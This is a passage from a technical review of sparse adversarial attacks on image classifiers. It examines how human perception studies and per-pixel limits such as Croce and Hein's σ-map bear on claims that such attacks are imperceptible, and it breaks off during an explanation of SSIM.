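Two 2026 studies of dense attacks asked people whether images had been altered, a task closer to an inspector's. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which introduces an attack that works through an image-generating network, showed eight people single images in random order and asked whether each was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images, also in random order, as "perturbed" or "clean". The reported results are averages over ten groups of users, for changes of up to 16 and up to 8 levels per colour value.

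Both studies report how people judged clean images, so it is possible to calculate d′, the viewers' sensitivity.

| Attack | Altered images called altered | Clean images called altered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| M-Attack-V2, up to 16 levels | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.85 |
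| M-Attack-V2, up to 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

Participants could tell images with changes of up to 16 levels from clean ones rather well, with a d′ of 1.85. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered images passed the human check even though participants were looking for changes, but the participants were cautious and called almost none of the clean images perturbed. Under the usual assumptions, viewers with this sensitivity would pick the altered image from a pair about 90% of the time. If they were less cautious and flagged 16% of clean images, they would catch about 80% of the altered ones.

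DiffAttack has almost the same detection rate but a lower d′, because the people who judged it raised more false alarms. 57% of its images passed as original, compared with 91.5% of clean images. The rate for clean images is the right baseline, so exceeding the 50% expected from guessing is not a sign of success.

These values of d′ are rough because the published percentages are averages over people or groups, and because a few more false alarms change d′ considerably when false alarms are rare. If participants in the M-Attack-V2 study had flagged 5% of the clean images instead of 2%, d′ would be 1.44. The samples are also small. *Latent Transfer Attack* describes its test with eight people as a directional signal, and Zhao and colleagues call theirs a small human study.

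Zhao and colleagues also compared the visibility of four attacks. They showed ten people 40 images, ten from each attack, and told them that exactly half had been perturbed, although all 40 had. Participants picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. Their choices included 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two, one of which was M-Attack-V2. Participants would have had to choose 20 images even if all four attacks had been obvious or all four invisible, so the four figures have to average 50%. The experiment therefore ranks the attacks by visibility but cannot give a detection rate for any of them.

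### Showing that a difference is absent

Someone who claims that a change is undetectable has to show that people respond to altered and clean images in the same way. Finding no statistically significant difference does not prove this, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers sometimes treat such a result as proof, and Fazlija and colleagues warn against this when they explain the design of SCOOTER.

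Suppose people can pick the altered image from a pair 60% of the time, so the change is slightly visible. If a researcher collects 20 answers, at least 15 must be correct to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. At a true rate of 60%, this happens in only about 13% of such studies, and in the other 87% the researcher finds no significant difference. The 13% is the study's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect.

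An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a difference would still be too small to matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies within those bounds. On SCOOTER's rating scale, which runs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), the bounds are 0.2 points in either direction. The method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test has to reject the possibility that clean images score more than 0.2 points above altered ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 points below. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. In these invented results, a positive difference means that clean images looked more real:

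| Difference in average rating | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | no | no |
| 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | no | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | yes | no |

The study in the top row found no difference, but it needs more data to show that there is none. In the forced-choice example, a researcher would need about 270 answers to show that the true rate of correct answers lies between 45% and 55%, even if exactly half of them were correct. To have a 90% chance of showing this when the change is truly invisible, the researcher should plan for about 1,100 independent answers.

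Fazlija and colleagues first tested three attacks that recolour images. To choose a sample size for later tests, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants for each of these attacks and found that the average ratings hardly varied between subsets. They therefore used 50 people for each of three further attacks, which use image generators. In total, 346 people gave 17,300 ratings of clean images and 17,300 of altered ones. None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images.

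Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs, which contained ordinary photo edits rather than attacks. They also had to pass attention checks, which used heavily corrupted images and written instructions hidden among the pictures. In the first experiment, only 74 of the 128 people recruited completed the study and passed every check. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, although the recruitment site had already excluded people who reported being colour-blind.

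Attention checks matter more here than in most experiments. Inattentive participants give random answers, which blur real differences. This usually makes a researcher's claim harder to prove, but it makes a claim that no difference exists easier to support.

SCOOTER would need changes before anyone used it on sparse attacks. Its bounds of 0.2 points come from how much ratings of clean images normally vary between groups, and they apply to averages over all images. Suppose a sparse attack's changes are hard to see in 95% of photographs but leave a white speck in a clear sky in the other 5%. If people rate the photographs with specks −2 and the rest +1, the specks lower the average by only 0.15 points, and the attack could pass as equivalent. A researcher would have to report results for smooth and textured backgrounds separately and fix the photographs' size on screen.

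## Limiting each change by the variation around the pixel

An attacker who wants to avoid white specks in clear skies can limit how much each pixel changes. The simplest limit is a fixed cap for every pixel of every image. Other methods calculate a separate limit for each pixel from the variation around it, so that pixels in gravel can change a lot and pixels in sky hardly at all.

### One cap for the whole picture

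SparseFool can enforce a fixed cap with little change. The attack already keeps every colour value between a lower and an upper bound, normally 0 and 255. To cap the changes at δ levels, Modas and colleagues move these bounds to δ below and δ above the original value, without leaving the range from 0 to 255. With a cap of 25, a value of 100 can end up between 75 and 125, and a value of 250 between 225 and 255. SparseFool fooled the network every time, whatever the cap.

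In his thesis, Modas writes that the cap makes the changes less perceptible without sacrificing sparsity. By his measurements, this holds only for caps above about 25 levels, because tighter caps force the attack to change more pixels. A change of 25 levels is fairly large. Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment typically noticed 96 scattered pixels on a panda when they changed by 31 levels, and a large square in its centre when it changed by 6 levels.

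Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, built a much tighter cap into the search itself. Their attack minimises

f(x + δ) + λ × (number of changed colour values), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, and λ (lambda) is the price of changing one more value. At a high enough price, the best choice is to change nothing. The attack starts near that price and lowers it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution, until the classifier makes an error. After every step it keeps only the largest changes, so the count cannot jump when the price falls. If the average change is well below the cap, the attack pushes the values it has already altered further before adding many new ones.

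Zhu and colleagues set ε to 0.05, or about 13 levels, and call it the "invisible threshold". Under this cap, the attack fooled ordinary classifiers every time.

| Images | Wrong label | Colour values changed | Share of all values | Fewest by an earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | any | 72 | 2.3% | 116 |
| CIFAR-10 | chosen in advance | 165 | 5.4% | 289 |
| ImageNet | any | 387 | 0.14% | 1,128 |
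| ImageNet | chosen in advance | 2,706 | 1.0% | 10,837 |

The 387 values on ImageNet are spread over 129 to 387 pixels, or 0.14% to 0.43% of the picture. SparseFool, with no cap, typically changed 0.14% of the pixels on the same type of network. If the two attacks search about equally well, an attacker limited to a cap of 13 levels has to change at most three times as many pixels.

In the four rows of the table, the total change divided by the number of changed values is 0.041 to 0.048, close to the cap of 0.05, so the choice of cap largely determines how visible the result is. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.05 because it is small compared with the full range, and they did not test it on viewers. This cap, about thirteen levels, may suit scattered pixels on a panda's fur but may not suit other surfaces in a photograph.

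### Why one cap does not suit a whole photograph

Croce and Hein object that a fixed cap does not depend on the picture. In an area of uniform colour, such as sky, people easily spot almost any variation, so the cap has to be very small to hide changes there.

Suppose neighbouring sky pixels have values around 0.7 and differ by one level, or about 1% in luminance. A cap of 0.05, about 13 levels, is too loose here because it lets a pixel become about 16% brighter than its surroundings. In foliage, the same cap is too tight, because a leaf pixel could change by 40 levels and still blend in. Under the linear model, the attacker must therefore change about three times as many leaf pixels to get the same effect as with 40-level changes. Tightening the cap to 2 levels would make changes in the sky harder to see, but it would raise that factor to twenty.

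Croce and Hein use their own capped attack to illustrate the problem, with caps of 0.2 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. They point to pixels whose colours do not match their neighbours and to marks on uniform backgrounds. On one handwritten 4, the changed pixels partly closed the gap at the top, which made the digit resemble a 9. A cap on magnitude therefore does not guarantee that people will miss the changes or still read the same digit.

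### Charging more for changes in smooth areas

An earlier method took a pixel's surroundings into account. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) changed ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount, once on a messy desk and once on a black bag. They judged the changes hard to detect on the desk but noticeable on the bag.

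Their attack computes the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours, a measure of how far the nine values typically lie from their average. The pixel's sensitivity is 1 divided by this deviation. The distance between two images is the sum of the magnitudes of the changes, each multiplied by its pixel's sensitivity. A change of 0.1 adds 1 to the distance where the deviation is 0.1, but 20 where it is 0.005. If all nine pixels are equal, the deviation is zero and any change to the pixel makes the distance infinite.

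The attack ranks pixels by the benefit of a small change, estimated from the gradient, divided by the pixel's sensitivity. In each round, it changes the top 20 pixels by 0.01 each. It stops when the total change, weighted by sensitivity, reaches a set limit.

A budget for the whole picture can still allow a visible change to a single pixel. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues set the budget to 70 because they had found that smaller distances "would not raise much human attention". Under that budget, the attack could raise one pixel by 0.3, or 77 levels, in a smooth area with a deviation of 0.005. That change would add 60 to the distance and leave an obvious speck. The attack will usually avoid such a pixel but may change it if the classifier is unusually sensitive there.

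The paper's section "Evaluate with Human Perception" consists of example pictures and the researchers' own opinion of them. The researchers also report that their attack had an average distance of 44.78 on MNIST and 51.98 on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.34 and 92.25 for the saliency-map attack, and they take this as support for the distance measure. But their attack picks pixels to keep this distance low, so it should score well whether or not the distance matches human vision. They then explain why the distances are larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although their averages are smaller on MNIST.

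### How the σ-map sets a limit

Croce and Hein replaced the shared budget with a limit for each pixel. They wanted to avoid changes along edges that run exactly horizontally or vertically, where people easily see an irregularity even if its colour resembles that of some neighbouring pixels. They also wanted to change a pixel's brightness without changing its colour much.

They call the resulting table of limits the σ-map (sigma map). For a grey image, with values from 0 to 1, the calculation has four steps:

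1. Take the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and compute the standard deviation of the three values.
2. Do the same with the pixel and its neighbours above and below.
3. Take the square root of the smaller deviation. This is σ.
4. Multiply σ by κ (kappa), a strength setting that is the same for the whole picture.

The new value of a pixel x then has to satisfy

y = x + λσ, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ,

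and the attack cuts off any part of the change that would leave the range from 0 to 1. Here λ is the strength and direction of the change to that pixel.

Suppose κ is 0.8 and a pixel has the value 0.5. Its left and right neighbours have the values 0.3 and 0.7, and those above and below have 0.4 and 0.6. The three values in the row average 0.5, and their squared differences from that average are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. The mean of these squared differences is 0.0267, and its square root gives a deviation of 0.163. In the column, the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, which give a deviation of 0.082. The limit is κ times the square root of the smaller deviation, or 0.8 × √0.082 ≈ 0.23, so the pixel can end up anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Without the square root in step 3, the limit would be 0.8 × 0.082 ≈ 0.065, and the range would shrink to 0.43 to 0.57.

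The example divides the sum of squared differences by three. Croce and Hein do not say whether they divide by three or, as statisticians often do for small samples, by two. Dividing by two would raise the limit to 0.25.

The next table applies the same calculation to other surroundings, again with κ = 0.8.

| Surroundings | Pixel | Left, right | Above, below | Smaller deviation | Limit | Limit without the square root |
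|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.082 | 0.23 | 0.065 |
| Flat row | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean vertical edge | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean diagonal edge | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.283 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Fine checkerboard | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Sky with steps of one level | 128/255 | 127/255, 129/255 | 127/255, 129/255 | 0.0032 | 0.045 | 0.0026 |

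In the flat row, the pixel and its neighbours to the left and right all have the value 0.5. The horizontal deviation is zero, so the limit is zero however much the picture varies from top to bottom. The limit is also zero beside a vertical edge, where brightness jumps from left to right but stays constant from top to bottom. With Luo and colleagues' window of nine pixels, the pixel beside this edge would have a deviation of 0.28 and count as an excellent place to hide a change.

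For colour images, Croce and Hein calculate σ separately for red, green and blue, and multiply instead of adding:

y = (1 + λσ) × x, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ.

All three colours of a pixel share the same λ. For example, if a brown pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, σ is 0.5 for each colour, and λ is 0.4, then every value grows by 20%, to 0.72, 0.48 and 0.24. The pixel gets brighter, but the proportions of its colours stay the same. If σ differs between the three colours, the proportions shift somewhat.

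The colour rule excludes the specks that unrestricted attacks produce. Three values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47, so σ cannot exceed 0.69. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, no colour value can change by more than about 27% of its original value. A black pixel cannot change at all, because its colour values are zero and the rule only multiplies them.

Multiplying a pixel's values also suits human vision better than adding a fixed step, which produces much more contrast on a dark pixel than on a bright one. Raising all three colours by 10% makes a pixel about 23% brighter at any starting value. The grey version of the σ-map lacks this advantage.

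### Searching within the limits

Croce and Hein combined the σ-map with two attacks. One is CornerSearch, their black-box attack that combines promising single-pixel changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the unrestricted version starts with 8,192 trial images, eight for each pixel. The σ-map version, σ-CornerSearch, starts with 2,048 because it tries each pixel only at its upper and lower limits.

The combination step works the same way in both. In the experiments on small images, the attack drew from the 100 most effective changes, favouring the more effective ones so that it picked the top change 199 times as often as the hundredth. It tested 1,000 random combinations of two pixels for each possible wrong label, and another 1,000 aimed at any error. It then tried three pixels, four and so on, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake.

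The other attack, σ-PGD, is white-box. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates between two steps. The first step moves the image in the direction that harms the classifier most, ignoring all limits. The second replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. To find that image, σ-PGD calculates the permitted λ that brings each pixel closest to the colour the first step gave it. It then keeps the changes to the k pixels where this reduces the distance most and restores the rest.

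σ-PGD always uses its full allowance of k pixels, while σ-CornerSearch stops early if it can. Croce and Hein found that σ-PGD's changes were more visible at the same κ. They suggest that σ-PGD sometimes moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, whereas σ-CornerSearch does not account for how pixels relate to each other. Two neighbouring pixels with equal values and a limit of 0.23 each can end up 0.46 apart. Reducing κ from 0.4 to 0.25 made the changes less visible on CIFAR-10 but also made the attack fail more often.

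### More changed pixels, less visible changes

The first figure in Croce and Hein's paper shows one photograph in four versions. Besides the original, there are three attacked copies:

- With no limit on magnitude, the attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes are clearly visible.
- With a fixed cap, it changed 2.7%, and the changes are again clearly visible.
- With the σ-map, it changed 2.7%, and Croce and Hein judge the changes imperceptible.

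If the photograph has 50,176 pixels, like the ImageNet pictures in their experiments, 0.04% is about 20 pixels and 2.7% is about 1,350. The changes they could not see were in the version with almost 70 times as many changed pixels. Comparing the two versions with 2.7% is just as informative, because they have the same L0 size and differ only in where the changes are and how large they are.

*GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents a later black-box attack, describes a similar case in which a rival attack changed fewer pixels, but its perturbations were more visible because of their location. This judgement is also based on example pictures.

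Further examples by Croce and Hein show how many extra pixels the limits require. The table gives the range over four pictures from each collection.

| Collection | No limit on magnitude | Fixed cap | σ-map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38% to 0.77% | 1.9% to 4.2% | 2.4% to 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% to 0.29% | 0.98% to 3% | 6.4% to 9.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.03% to 0.2% | 3.2% to 7.4% | 2.7% to 6.5% |

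On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the unrestricted attack needed two or three pixels and the σ-map attack needed 66 to 98. On the ImageNet photographs, the σ-map attack changed about as many pixels as the attack with a fixed cap of 0.05. An attacker on large photographs may therefore be able to switch from a fixed cap to the σ-map without changing more pixels, but four pictures are too few to establish this, and the result would change with a different cap or κ.

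### How many attacks fail under the σ-map

Many images have no successful attack within the limits, or none that the search can find. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, on 500 images per collection. On CIFAR-10, they let CornerSearch change up to 10 pixels and both σ attacks up to 100 pixels with κ = 0.4. They tested an ordinary classifier and four others whose training included attacked images.

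| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy without attack | CornerSearch, 10 pixels | σ-PGD, 100 pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 52.4% |
| Trained against small L∞ changes | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained against small L2 changes | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% | 66.0% |
| Trained against unrestricted sparse changes | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% | 58.2% |
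| Trained against σ-PGD | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% | 67.6% |

The ordinary classifier labeled only 2.2% of the images correctly after an attack changed ten pixels without restriction. It labeled 27.6% and 52.4% correctly after the two σ attacks, which used 100 pixels. This comparison understates how much the limits weaken the attack, because the σ attacks could not have done better with 10 pixels than with 100.

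Croce and Hein put the success rate of sparse and imperceivable attacks on ordinary classifiers at 50% to 70%. This matches the results for σ-PGD, which fooled the ordinary classifier on about 69% of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise have labelled correctly and, with 50 pixels and κ = 0.8, on about 50% of such MNIST images. σ-CornerSearch makes less visible changes, but its success rates were about 41% and 19%, so the quoted range describes only the more visible of the two attacks.

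Training against one kind of sparse attack gave much less protection against the other. The classifier trained on unrestricted sparse changes kept 46.0% of its labels under CornerSearch, far more than any other classifier. Under σ-PGD it kept only 34.6%, fewer than the classifiers trained against dense changes. Training against σ-PGD raised robust accuracy under that attack to 62.8% but left the classifier with almost no robustness to unrestricted changes of ten pixels. A system trained only against hidden changes may therefore still be fooled by a few obvious ones.

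All these figures date from 2019 and depend on how well the attacks searched, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. The current standard evaluation of sparse attacks cannot update them because its adversary, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes it, may give each changed pixel any value.

### Where the limits are too loose or too tight

Croce and Hein introduced the square root partly to allow the attack larger changes. It raises small deviations proportionally more than large ones, while a deviation of zero stays zero. If s is the smaller deviation, the limit for a grey pixel is κ√s, which is κ/√s times the deviation. With κ = 0.8, this ratio is about 1.5 at the diagonal edge in the table of surroundings, 2.8 in the worked example and 14 in the sky. The limit is therefore loosest, relative to the local variation, where a change is easiest to see. In the worked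 example, the pixel can become brighter than its brightest neighbour or darker than its darkest.

The limit is zero only when three values are exactly equal. The black background of an MNIST digit meets this condition, so the σ-map allows no change there. The sky in a photograph usually contains slight noise. With steps of one level between neighbours, a grey sky pixel can change by 0.045, or almost 12 levels, which is close to the fixed cap that Zhu and colleagues use. The setting for CIFAR-10 is stricter. With κ = 0.4, a sky pixel's blue value of 0.8 can change by fewer than 5 levels, and a single change of that size may well go unnoticed.

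The limit does not protect diagonal edges. A pixel on the dark side of a diagonal edge has one bright neighbour beside it and another above or below, so both deviations are large. In the table, such a pixel can move by 0.43, which would leave a bump on a smooth outline. Croce and Hein claim to protect only edges that run along the rows or columns of pixels, but *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, states that the σ term keeps the attack away from edges in general.

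Three pixels in a row are also too few to show a larger pattern. The middle of a stripe three pixels wide has identical neighbours on both sides, so its limit is zero, even if the picture is full of irregular stripes that would hide a change. In a fine checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6, every pixel differs from its neighbours, and the σ-map allows a square of 0.6 to rise to 0.85. People would probably notice this change because it breaks a regular pattern. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) argues more broadly that neither the σ-map nor the method by Luo and colleagues is aligned with human vision, because neither explicitly models textures, edges, luminance contrast or the frequencies in an image.

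These weaknesses would matter less if someone had set κ by measuring what people see. Croce and Hein used 0.8 for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10 in their main tests, 0.9 and 0.6 when training classifiers, and 0.6 and 0.25 to make σ-PGD less visible, but they didn't derive any of these values from tests with observers. Researchers could calibrate κ by changing one pixel at a time on many backgrounds and finding the value at which viewers detect 75% of the changes in a forced-choice test. If the σ-map describes visibility well, that value should be about the same for sky, foliage and diagonal edges. This would calibrate κ only for single pixels, since κ does not control how neighbouring changes combine.

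### The evidence that nobody sees the changes

Croce and Hein report no test with human viewers in their paper or its appendix. Their claim that people cannot see the changes rests on their own inspection of pictures. The wording of this claim also varies. The title calls the attacks "imperceivable", the abstract calls them "almost non-perceivable", and the introduction says that the changes are typically not visible.

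The pictures are some evidence, since they show the original with the altered version, and many include an enlarged section. But the researchers chose the examples, and there are too few to establish how often the method leaves a visible mark. Someone who has looked at many of these images also knows what to expect from the σ-map, which may bias their judgement in either direction.

Later papers have repeated the claim without new measurements. *Back in Black* calls the σ term essential to making the attack imperceptible to humans. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* says the versions with per-pixel limits make the perturbations harder to see, but warns that the relationship between pixel norms and human perception is not straightforward.

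Researchers' own impressions have proved unreliable for other attacks. Fazlija and colleagues note that earlier papers had described the attacks that failed their SCOOTER test as imperceptible. Those attacks change far more of the picture than the σ-map allows, so their failure is a reason to test the claim about the σ-map, but not to reject it.

Some recent work on sparse attacks makes weaker claims about imperceptibility. *XSPA* (2026) compares an attack that changes pixels along an X-shaped pattern with one that changes the most influential pixels, under the same limits. The influential-pixel method stayed closer to the original by average squared error, while the X-shaped attack stayed closer by SSIM and a measure based on a neural network. The paper describes its perturbations as "sparse" and "low-coverage" and does not treat attack success as evidence of imperceptibility.

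## Visibility maps and perceptual distances

Some methods use a larger neighbourhood than the σ-map's four neighbouring pixels, or use a network trained to find places where changes are hard to detect. Others score the whole altered picture with a measure meant to match human judgement, or let people choose among candidate pictures during the search.

### A map learned by two competing networks

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool: Distortion-Aware Sparse Adversarial Attack*, object that each value in the σ-map depends only on a tiny patch, and that the map may not reflect what the picture shows. Their attack learns a distortion map, which gives each pixel a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1, with high values where a change would show. Liu and colleagues, who compared changes in smooth and textured areas, gave a different attack the same name.

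The map comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. For each training photograph, the process is:

1. The generator produces a map for the photograph.
2. The program draws random noise of up to 8 levels in either direction, multiplies it at each pixel by 1 − ρ, and adds the result to the photograph. A pixel with ρ = 0.9 gets a tenth of its noise.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the original from this picture and from a copy with the full noise.
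4. The generator adjusts its map so that the discriminator mistakes the partly noisy picture for an original.

The generator could succeed trivially by setting ρ to 1 everywhere, which would add no noise. Training therefore penalises large values of ρ, so the generator learns to use them only where noise would reveal that the picture has been altered.

This process involves no human judgement. The map predicts where a network will detect faint noise spread over many pixels, but the attack uses it to place changes of up to 255 levels on a few pixels. For example, a patch of grass that hides noise of 5 levels may not hide a white speck.

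### How the map and the gradient choose pixels

The attack first turns the map into weights. The 30% of pixels with the highest ρ get a weight of 0, which rules them out, and the 25% with the lowest get a weight of 1. For the pixels in between, the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 as ρ increases. If the thresholds are ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, for example, a pixel with ρ = 0.7 has a weight of 0.25.

In each round, the attack multiplies the gradient at each unused pixel by the pixel's weight and selects the pixels with the largest results. With the weight of 0.25, a gradient of 8 becomes 2, so the attack would select a pixel with a gradient of 3 ahead of it if a change there would be well hidden. It then changes the values of all the pixels selected so far and recalculates the gradient. SparseFool, by contrast, changes each selected value only once.

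Because the thresholds are percentages, they depend on the other pixels in the same photograph. If clear sky fills 90% of a picture, the attack may still use at least two-thirds of the sky. In a picture of only gravel, it rules out 30% of the pixels even if every pixel would hide a change equally well. The map also has no influence on the size of the changes, so the attack can change any pixel it selects by as much as the cap allows.

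A second stage removes early choices that turn out to be unnecessary. The attack resets the pixel with the smallest change to its original value and tests the remaining pattern at every strength from 1 level up to the cap. If any version still fools the classifier, the attack keeps the weakest one that does and tries the next pixel. Otherwise, it puts the pixel's change back. Because this stage doesn't use the map and starts with the smallest changes, it may remove a change that nobody would have seen and leave a conspicuous one.

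Dong and colleagues compared the attack with SparseFool on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks always succeeded. The table gives the median number of changed pixels.

| Cap on each change | ImageNet, GreedyFool | ImageNet, SparseFool | CIFAR-10, GreedyFool | CIFAR-10, SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 levels (no cap) | 27 | 80.5 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 levels | 41 | 94 | 8 | 14 |
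| 10 levels | 222.5 | 615 | 34 | 128 |

These results also show that attacks must change more pixels when each change is kept smaller. When the limit on the change to each pixel is tightened from 255 to 100 levels on ImageNet, SparseFool needs 17% more pixels and GreedyFool needs 52% more. SparseFool is the weaker search, so its results understate how much extreme pixel values reduce the number of pixels needed.

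### Detectors in place of viewers

Dong and colleagues are inconsistent about what people can see. They introduce the map because sparse changes are usually clearly visible, but later say that invisibility to people is easy to achieve because existing perturbations are already very small. They therefore tested whether machines could detect the changes, using two detectors. One came from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. The other was a neural network trained to separate altered images from clean ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

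| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change, in levels | Steganalysis detection rate | Trained network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 80,372 | 1 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| SparseFool, no cap | 81 | 255 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GreedyFool, no cap | 27 | 255 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| GreedyFool, cap of 10 | 222.5 | 10 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool, cap of 2.5 | 1,121 | 2.5 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The steganalysis detector almost always caught dense changes of a single level, which hardly anyone would see, but it missed about a quarter of SparseFool's uncapped changes, which Dong and colleagues call obvious to a human. Its detection rate therefore doesn't indicate what people notice.

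The trained network detected the sparse changes less accurately as the cap tightened, but that was because the changes were smaller, not because of the map. A separate comparison with the cap fixed at 10 levels shows the map's own effect. Without the map, the attack changed a median of 161 pixels and the network was right 75.4% of the time. With the map, it changed 222.5 pixels and the network's accuracy fell to 67.9%. Better placement thus made the changes harder for a network to detect, but the attack had to change 38% more pixels. The changes in this comparison were about as large as the noise used to train the map, so it gives little indication of how well the map hides a change of 255 levels.

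### Charging for distortion in an evolutionary search

The one-pixel attack puts all its strength into one place. To make the changes less visible, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, spread them over five pixels and added a charge for their size. The search still uses differential evolution, but it now favours candidates with the lowest value of

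F = 0.25 × P + 0.75 × C,

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. C measures the cost: the average changes to red, green and blue, added together and divided by 256.

The weights determine how much distortion a gain in success can offset. Lowering P from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces F by 0.2, enough to offset a rise in C of about 0.27, or 68 levels over the three colours (about 23 each). Su and colleagues found that giving P more weight made the changes drastically larger.

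They attacked three CIFAR-10 networks. With small steps, the search fooled the networks on 56% to 78% of the images and changed each colour of the five pixels by an average of 15 to 23 levels. With larger steps, it succeeded on 61% to 78% of the images, with average changes of 19 to 25 levels. The abstract pairs the higher success rates with the smaller changes, but no single setting achieved both.

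On ImageNet, the reported average change was only 2.36 levels, with a success rate of 31.87%. Su and colleagues used a random sample of 250 photographs and do not mention excluding those the network already mislabelled. Such photographs would count as successes without any change, so the results may overstate how well tiny changes work.

The distortion penalty has two weaknesses as a measure of visibility. It averages over the five pixels, so changing one by 80 levels and four by 5 gets the same penalty as changing all five by 20. It also ignores location, so a changed pixel gets the same penalty in sky as in leaves. Su and colleagues compared examples from the two attacks by eye and judged that few or none of the five pixels were noticeable. That is plausible for changes of about 20 levels, but they did not test it on other viewers.

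### Keeping out of homogeneous regions

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested their method on people. The method calculates the local entropy around each pixel and steers changes away from uniform regions, such as clear sky. Entropy measures how varied the grey values in a neighbourhood are. It is the sum of −p × log p over all the values, where p is the share of pixels in the neighbourhood with a given value.

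The entropy of a neighbourhood, in bits, is 0 if all its pixels have the same grey value, 1 if it has two equally common values, and 4.3 if it has twenty equally common values. Göpfert and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 4.2 in their experiment to decide where the attack could make changes. If they measured in bits, the attack could make changes only where the neighbourhood had at least 19 different grey values.

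Entropy does not depend on how far apart the values are. If every grey level counts separately, a smooth patch of sky that runs through twenty adjacent levels has the same entropy as gravel with twenty widely spaced ones. The map would then allow changes in the sky, where people easily see them.

The underlying attack can change every pixel in the permitted regions, so it is not sparse. It faces a similar trade-off, though, because confining an attack to less of the picture requires larger changes there. In one example with randomly drawn maps, the attack needed 14 steps when the map's average strength was 0.43 and 86 steps when it was 0.04.

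Thirty-five people compared 80 photographs with exact copies, versions altered by an ordinary dense attack, and versions altered by the entropy-based attack. They saw each pair side by side for five seconds and then answered "identical" or "different". They called the entropy-based pairs identical more than half the time, far more often than the ordinary attack's pairs.

In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, people almost always called exact copies identical, but they did so significantly less often when comparing the entropy-based images with their originals. They must therefore have seen some of the changes, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they did not perceive these images as different from the originals. The appendix also mentions faint artifacts, particularly around pronounced edges.

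The experiment is good evidence that moving changes into complex regions of an image makes a dense attack harder to see, even when the original is shown beside it. The benefit may be smaller for sparse attacks that use extreme pixel values, because texture masks those values less well.

### The structural similarity index for one altered pixel

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares two pictures one small window at a time. For each window, it uses the mean brightness of the two versions (μ₁ and μ₂), their variances (σ₁² and σ₂²) and their covariance (σ₁₂), which is high when both versions are bright and dark in the same places. The score for the window is

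SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + a) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + a)] × [(2σ₁₂ + b) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + b)].

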